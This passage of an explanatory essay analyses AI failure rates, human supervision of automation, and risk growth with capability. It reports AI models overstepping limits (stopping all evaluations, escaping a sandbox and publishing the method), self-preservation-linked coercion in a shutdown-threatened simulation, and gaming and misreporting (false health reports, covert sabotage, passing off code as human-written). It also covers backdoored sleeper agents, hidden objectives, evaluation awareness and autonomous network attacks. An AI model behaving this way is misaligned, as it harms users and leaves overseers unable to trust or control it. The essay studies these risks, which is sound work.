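Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. They warn that a model could lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password after the word that the score measures. They found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies from a trained model, compared with 388 before training. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the method still needs to be tested on leading models.

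Another approach is to make failures common enough to count. Using a technique called importance sampling, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in five, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give those same answers. The original's failure rate is then one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about that size from 500 answers.

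Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of safety training instead. They trained a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. A test of 2,000 runs typically found no failures, which doesn't establish how often they occur. To estimate the rate, they compared the model's word probabilities before and after the training, shifted them in the opposite direction until failures were frequent, and extrapolated to the trained model. With about 1,000 checked runs, the method can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Testers still have to know which failure they are looking for and have access to the model's word probabilities.

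### Where the assumptions fail for AI

All these calculations are valid only if the test cases resemble real use. A system's overall failure rate is an average over different kinds of task, weighted by how common each kind is. If one kind makes up one in ten million tasks and always ends in failure, three million trials have a 74% chance of never including it. If a new product then raises that share to one in 1,000, a system that handles a billion tasks a day will fail on them a million times a day, although the model hasn't changed.

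OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

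The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The error arose mainly because the test software differed from the live system. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that its predecessor's rates would continue, but they were usually better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

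The method has more trouble with agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent use the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the files and websites. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Old conversations are least informative about the new jobs people will give a more capable model, which are the jobs that raise N and D in the formula for expected harm.

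Trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 3,000 scenarios and reword each one 1,000 times. If the outcome depends only on the scenario, they have 3,000 trials instead of three million, and finding no failures gives a bound of one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Rewording can still be useful, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent changes of wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So nobody can tell from the number of prompts alone how many independent trials a test contains.

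The system must also stay the same. Fixing one fault may introduce another, so a record from before the fix no longer fully applies. AI developers adjust a model's instructions and retrain the model even after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

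Finally, the rule of three assumes that nobody chooses the tasks in response to the system's behaviour, but an attacker does. If only one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it a million times and share it with others. A model may also recognize tests and behave better during them, in which case three million clean trials would put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but not in use.

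## Experiments on people who supervise almost reliable machines

Tests can miss rare faults, so developers also count on people to notice them while a system is in use. If people check less carefully as the system improves, the share of faults that nobody catches, u, will rise.

A more reliable machine can lead to better results even if its supervisor becomes less careful. Suppose a machine makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 90, so ten get through. A better machine makes only ten mistakes in the same number of tasks, but the supervisor has grown careless and catches five. Only five mistakes now get through, even though the supervisor misses half of them instead of a tenth. Many experiments measure either how well people supervise or the combined result, but not both.

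### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens to the operators of industrial plants and aircraft when computers handle most of the control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over is hard partly because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. And they need to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their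 shift to get a feel for this, but there may not be time for that in an emergency.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automated monitors for AI agents have the same problem. Some plants made operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

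Companies install a computer because it makes some decisions better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can't follow the computer's calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People who review the work of an AI model that outperforms specialists are in much the same position, except where a simple program can check the answer, as with a formal proof.

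Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so simulator training would have to teach general strategies. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to control.

The first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might therefore require the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't establish how large these effects are.

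### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Psychologists have named one version of this problem the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the automation works and make it worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them had published in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

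Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. In a hospital, for example, a computer might only flag abnormal symptoms, or it might also suggest a diagnosis, choose a treatment and give the drug. The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is 1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

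For routine work, the average over 16 experiments was 0.51. For how well people did when the automation broke down and they had to take over, the average over nine experiments was −0.34. Five of the nine found that people did worse after more automation, three found practically no relation, and one found that they did better. People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to decline with more automation, with an average of −0.29 over 11 experiments.

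These figures measure how consistent the effects were, not how large. A slight loss of performance in every comparison would produce the same figure as a disastrous loss in every comparison. The figures also can't show whether the gains in routine operation outweighed the losses, because that depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm each failure does. Most of the participants were students.

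The effect seemed strongest when the computer went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The average correlation between that change and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is the most relevant figure in the meta-analysis for AI agents, which choose and carry out their own actions, but it is also one of the least certain because it came from only two experiments.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness was predicted to fall with more automation, but it rose. The researchers also did not observe the expected decline in performance after an automation failure.

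Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in a valve in the simulated plant, not in the automation. The automation was a computer system that guided crews through test procedures, and it worked throughout. A working guidance system may well help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the guidance itself breaks down or gives bad advice.

They also objected that the awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time. Eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the study didn't measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open for complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The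 Harder They Fall* (2020).

The objection about the valve seems right, but the experiment is still evidence against the broader claim that automation makes professionals less alert to everything. Its results suggest that an AI system could help people find faults elsewhere, even if they are poor at finding faults in the system itself.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua used a simple mathematical model to explain how better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer, but a reviewer checks only if this raises the chance of being right by at least ten percentage points. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking adds 15 points, so the reviewer checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking adds only five points, so the reviewer accepts every answer and 5% of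 the decisions are wrong. With a perfect AI, mistakes fall to zero again.

In this model, mistakes are most common when the AI is good but not perfect, as the argument for a peak in danger predicts. But the model assumes that anyone who makes an effort will get the right answer, which is unrealistic for difficult work.

Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

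Recruiters were randomly assigned either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or over 99% of the time. They were told how accurate their AI was. Each recruiter assessed 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 that counted towards the results. The results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Share of its advice that recruiters followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
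|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but they did not open significantly more sections of the applications. The two groups' interview decisions were almost equally accurate, and chance could easily explain the one-point gap. On a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better by about 0.2 points, which was on the border of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that people try less hard with a better AI than that they judge less accurately.

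Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters would have done best by never intervening. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. They rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations, although only about 15 were wrong, so at least 11 of the rejections must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15 of every 100 recommendations.

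A nearly perfect AI raised the accuracy of experienced recruiters by about 11 percentage points and that of less experienced ones by about 17. According to Dell'Acqua, experienced recruiters were more likely to think independently, which helped only when the AI was poor.

Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, which is reasonable when every mistake does about the same harm. But a person supervising an AI agent might do more good by stopping it once from deleting a company's records than harm by delaying dozens of sensible actions, and counting right and wrong decisions doesn't measure how much each one matters.

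Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy between the two groups. The instructions described the AIs in slightly different words as well as different numbers. They said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording might have affected how hard recruiters tried. Collins is more optimistic that the difference in effort is real.

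### Doctors, drivers and programmers

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who had become used to this help did worse without it. The 19 doctors they studied, at four Polish centres, had almost 28 years' experience on average.

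In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the centres used AI on some days but not others, and on the days without it the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but no better than before the AI was introduced. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the doctors got worse at working without AI, and that using it brought no improvement over the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues add that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

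The study has serious weaknesses. The patients before and after were different people, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were. The average number of advanced adenomas, which include the more dangerous growths, hardly changed per colonoscopy.

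"Deskilling" may also be the wrong explanation. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when they had no AI to help them, which would probably be easier to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the abilities of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much for unrelated reasons in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma in that time.

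A longer study found no such decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), researchers at a single centre studied over 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it, even without AI, and the others did not change. The result is evidence against the idea that supervisors inevitably lose their skills, though it calls for some caution because the research team included developers of the AI system.

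*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) provides better evidence on how well doctors perform with AI. It reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals and clinics, in which AI increased adenoma detection among doctors of every skill level. The researchers compared 42 randomly selected facilities that had the AI devices with 97 control facilities. Because the comparison doctors worked at different facilities, the bias that worried Budzyń and colleagues is less likely. Doctors could still have become worse at finding adenomas without AI, but patients who had AI-assisted examinations benefited.

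These results apply only partly to AI agents. A doctor still carries out the whole examination, and the AI adds a second check. An agent does the work itself, so its supervisor has less reason to look closely and gets less practice at the job.

Partly automated cars are a closer comparison because the car steers while the driver watches. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Others found that supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it.

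Software companies now face the problem on a large scale, because AI can write code faster than people can read it. If a firm's programmers used AI to make twice as many code changes, and the firm reverted the same share of them as before, that would be some evidence that human review had kept up.

But it would also be consistent with more harm. The firm would be reverting twice as many changes as before, and programmers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. If reviewers became careless and the faults they missed took time to appear, the share could stay flat, or even fall, while hidden faults accumulated.

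### When faults are much rarer

A recruiter with the 85% AI would have received about five wrong recommendations among the 32 applications that counted. The near-superintelligent system in the earlier illustrative table has a serious fault once in 10,000 tasks. Someone reviewing 100 of its tasks a day would encounter one such fault about every 100 working days, or roughly five months. The recruiter experiment can't show how well people would catch faults that rare, but Bainbridge's point about attention suggests they would do worse.

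An employer could plant harmless faults in the work to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. Bainbridge advised against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Distrust can do harm too, as the recruiters' many wrong rejections show. Reviewers might accept planted faults more readily if the employer revealed each one straight afterwards, so they could still judge the system by its real record. But catching every planted fault would only show that a reviewer can catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

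## How failure rates and possible damage change as models improve

The formula for expected harm implies that an AI model can become more dangerous even as its faults become rarer. Anthropic described such a case in April 2026, when it called Claude Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. The measurements behind that statement, and those for later models, are the closest thing so far to a test of the formula.

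### The mountain guide

Anthropic explained the statement by comparing a careless novice mountain guide with a careful veteran. Clients hire the veteran for harder climbs, and the veteran can take them to the most remote parts of the mountain, so they may be in more danger than the novice's clients. If the veteran makes a tenth as many mistakes but each is twenty times as likely to kill someone, a climb with the veteran is twice as dangerous as one with the novice.

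The company gave three reasons why the same could apply to AI. A more capable model does more damage when it acts on a wrong goal or badly misunderstands a request, which raises D. It often uses methods that an ordinary user wouldn't think of, so a casual check is less likely to reveal a problem. People also give it more freedom and more powerful tools, and watch it less closely, because it usually works well alone. The last two effects raise u, the share of faults that nobody catches in time, and the extra tools also raise D.

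A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it stopped every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running. In another case, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

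Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all with early versions of the model. It attributed the higher incident rate mainly to wider use and only partly to worse behaviour in those versions. Yet on tests of how a model chooses to act, every version seemed safer than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If that is right, the number of tasks, N, grew by a larger factor than the fault rate, p, fell. This is the most direct evidence for the argument that improvement can increase danger, but it comes from one company's internal use, and a count of incidents doesn't measure how much damage they did.

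A guide can also refuse a climb, and people can likewise choose not to use a model for a risky task. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse. How much D grows therefore depends partly on the people who decide what a model may access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* considers a case outside their control, in which unauthorized users get hold of the model and cause a serious failure, deliberately or by accident.

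### How often models act destructively

Anthropic built a test of the behaviour that worried it most in Mythos Preview. The model takes over a half-finished job that is hard to complete without side effects, with little time and nobody to ask for guidance. A second model simulates the computer system it is working on. The model fails if it does something destructive that nobody authorized, or if it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution. Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5% of the time. Both rates were the lowest of any Claude model in the comparison.

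A wiki page about the system card, *Overview*, describes this as a fall in destructive actions from 25% to 0.8% in two generations. The 0.8% seems to combine the two kinds of failure, so it overstates how often the model did damage. If the 25% also combines them, the total failure rate fell about 31-fold, and expected harm per task fell too unless u × D grew more than 31-fold. Nobody has published a measurement of u or D.

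Failure rates are much lower in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke failures. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own staff's use found that the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour, such as planting a security flaw in a program and then reporting it as a discovery, appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, and only with early versions.

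These rates look tiny partly because they are measured per completion, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one job. At 0.01% per completion, a job that takes 200 completions has about a 2% chance of including at least one attempt to get round a restriction. If the next model takes on jobs ten times as long and its rate per completion stays the same, the chance rises to about 18%. A developer could therefore report a constant or even falling rate while a growing share of jobs included such an attempt.

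Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessors on some measurements. Outside testers gave models records of research sessions that already contained small acts of sabotage and let them continue. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When it did so, its actions didn't match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these figures suggests that Mythos Preview covertly continued the sabotage at least 30 times as often as Opus 4.6. Few real sessions begin with sabotage, so this doesn't estimate p in normal use, but it suggests that u may rise with capability even when supervisors are no less careful.

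Another outside partner, Andon Labs, had an early version compete with older Claude models at running simulated vending machines. Under the instructions, only the most profitable competitor would avoid being shut down. Unlike either older model, the early version made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices.

Anthropic also discovered the most worrying incidents late, only after staff began using the model. It had first kept the earliest usable version from most of its staff for 24 hours while researchers tested it, and they found no sign of a lasting wrong goal. According to the company, its testing software did not imitate very long working sessions well. Such sessions are becoming more common as models improve.

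### Whether each new model behaves better than the last

The improvement in behaviour did not continue with Anthropic's next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, although it was the most capable model the company had trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in June, rates its behaviour as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and roughly level with Opus 4.8's. For example, Mythos 5 reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly, and it tried to pass its own code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

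The smaller models that followed still showed no steady trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning properties.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept unproven claims of permission. Under pressure, it was also more willing than recent models to assert things it had evidence were false, if the falsehood seemed harmless.

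Monitoring again found workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The figures for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 are both upper limits, so the true rate could have risen or fallen tenfold between April and September and both figures would still be correct. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing a secret side task without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

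Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Its system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a biology and materials exercise in which graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, nearly double the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But the model shared one of its predecessors' main faults, "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited research that was only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. No team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

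OpenAI's models have prompted a similar disagreement. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra for "respecting task boundaries", but that independent tests found cases in which it exceeded its permissions. Gooding was writing for a company that sells protection against supply chain attacks. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can exceed its permissions less often than its predecessor but still do so sometimes.

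The series can't support a precise curve. Anthropic's main behavioural audit uses one AI model to invent situations and another to score the results, and it covered about 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview. Anthropic keeps changing the scenarios, the tools and the model that runs the tests, so scores in different cards aren't directly comparable, and only comparisons within the same card are reasonably safe. Those comparisons show large gains up to April 2026, then small movements up and down while capability kept rising. Anthropic later found more serious recklessness in real incidents than any it had described in the cards.

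### Whether consistency keeps pace with accuracy

Users can't tell from an average failure rate which tasks an agent will fail. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20, while a second has an 80% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any of them. Both have an average failure rate of 20%. Users of the first agent can learn which 20 tasks to do themselves, but the second could fail at any task. If it is given the same task five days in a row, it has only a 33% chance of succeeding every time.

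In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested agents based on 14 models on general research questions that require tools such as a web browser, and on simulated customer service tasks. They used twelve measures to assess how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats a task, how well it copes with altered conditions, how predictable its failures are and how severe its errors are. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

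Consistency might lag for a mathematical reason. If an agent has probability s of succeeding at a task, two attempts give the same result with probability s² + (1 − s)². That is 82% when s is 0.1, 50% when s is 0.5 and 82% again when s is 0.9. An agent that is learning to do a task therefore becomes less consistent before it becomes more consistent. Since people tend to give agents jobs at the edge of the agents' abilities, some jobs are always in that unpredictable middle range, although those jobs change over time.

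This gives some support to the argument that danger peaks before full capability. People decide how closely to check an agent largely based on its past successes, and an inconsistent agent may succeed at a job several times before failing at it. But the study tested models older than those of late 2026, on tasks much shorter than the week-long jobs that agents can now finish. It is not known whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has since narrowed.

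### Whether abler models fail coherently or erratically

A model that pursues a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. A model that merely loses its way should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard piece of statistics to tell these apart. They had models attempt the same problem many times and divided the average error into two parts:

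error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. If the correct answer is 100, a model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10, no variance and a mean squared error of 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias, a variance of 100 and the same error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

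They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. On every task, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its failures were. Larger models were usually more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but on hard problems they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that steadily improves a numerical score. Bigger networks made smaller errors, but their bias shrank faster than their variance.

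Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, harm is more likely to come from a reckless agent than from a scheming one, and some of it should be preventable. For example, the average of four independent attempts has a quarter of the variance of a single attempt. But this works only for tasks that people can repeat before acting on the result, which rules out irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

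Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can grow while failures of both kinds become rarer. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though total error has fallen by four fifths. Bias also isn't the same as a wrong goal. A model can have a large bias and no goal at all if it misreads a question in the same way every time, and a model that conceals a wrong goal could answer every test question correctly. The study is good evidence that greater size doesn't by itself make models behave consistently, but much weaker evidence about whether a fully capable system would have goals of its own.

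### How much damage a model could do

The clearest measurements of growth in D come from computer security. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results from a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

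That network was weakly defended, so the institute built harder ones. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the hardest, a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

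The conditions favoured the models, as the institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The sample is also small. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. But the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, so an attacker who failed once could easily afford to try again. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

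A test of a whole network can exaggerate how suddenly ability changes, because an attack that nearly works counts as a failure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company, used many separate challenges and found a large but less abrupt improvement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
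| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

This is partly because small gains multiply over a long task. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of an attack's 32 steps right and can't retry any of them, it will finish about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 72% of the time. With a tenth as many mistakes per step, the model completes the attack about 20 times as often. Greater skill lowers p in useful work but also raises D in harmful work, and developers can't easily get the first effect without the second.

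These tests measure what a model can do when told to attack, not how often it would attack on its own or how much damage a typical accident does. An agent that corrupts a spreadsheet does the same damage whether or not it could also break into a power company. The results matter for the worst cases, in which a model treats a security barrier as an obstacle to its task or a criminal gets past the model's safeguards. OpenAI applies its highest risk category, "Critical", to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach that level.

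Defenders can use the same skill, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's value to them justified the risks of its behaviour. Neither company has published a figure for harm prevented to compare with the incidents, so nobody can yet say whether net harm has risen.

### From these models to a fully capable one

All of these measurements come from systems that still make serious errors. They can show whether danger has grown so far, but they would look much the same whether danger later falls at full capability or keeps rising.

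In the earlier illustrative table, the fully capable system was safer than the near-superintelligent one only if its fault rate was below one in 20 million. If destructive actions kept falling 31-fold every two generations from Mythos Preview's 0.3%, they would reach that level after six or seven generations. This is not a reliable forecast, because the next frontier model was slightly worse and the 0.3% comes from situations designed to cause trouble. The calculation mostly shows how far a good test result is from the fault rate a fully capable system would need.

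The trend might also change direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models' abilities and tendencies could shift suddenly as the models grow. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the extreme case, and it too would follow a long series of improving scores.

Newer models also seem to identify more tests as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), collects the company's figures for how often a model's internal activity suggests that it took an audit for a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Some of the measured improvement in alignment could therefore occur only during tests.

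## Experiments on whether tests can find hidden faults in a model

A clean test result can mean that a model has no hidden fault or that the testers missed one. To measure how well testers find faults, researchers build a model with a known fault and give it to people or AI agents who aren't told what the fault is. They call this an *auditing game*.

An influential early experiment planted faults in models to test whether safety training would remove them, rather than whether testers could find them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one form of it taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely. Developers therefore can't assume that safety training removes a fault they haven't found.

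In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of testers could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to seek high scores from the programs that grade AI answers, whether or not users would want the result, and to keep this objective secret. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Those three could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

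People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, describes AI agents that can replay it with no memory of earlier attempts. A single agent found the model's hidden objective 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents did best when they could search the training data and inspect the model's internals. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used the same game to develop them.

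Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Detection rates in newer games

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some copies flattered every user, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was correct.

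| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering in a chat. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. The helper is a second AI model that supplies many varied inputs. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. Steering, which alters the model's internal activity, hurt the investigation because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

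Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% when they had instilled the fault through documents describing the behaviour and used the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% when they had used example conversations and the stronger training.

These rates limit how much a clean audit can show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%.

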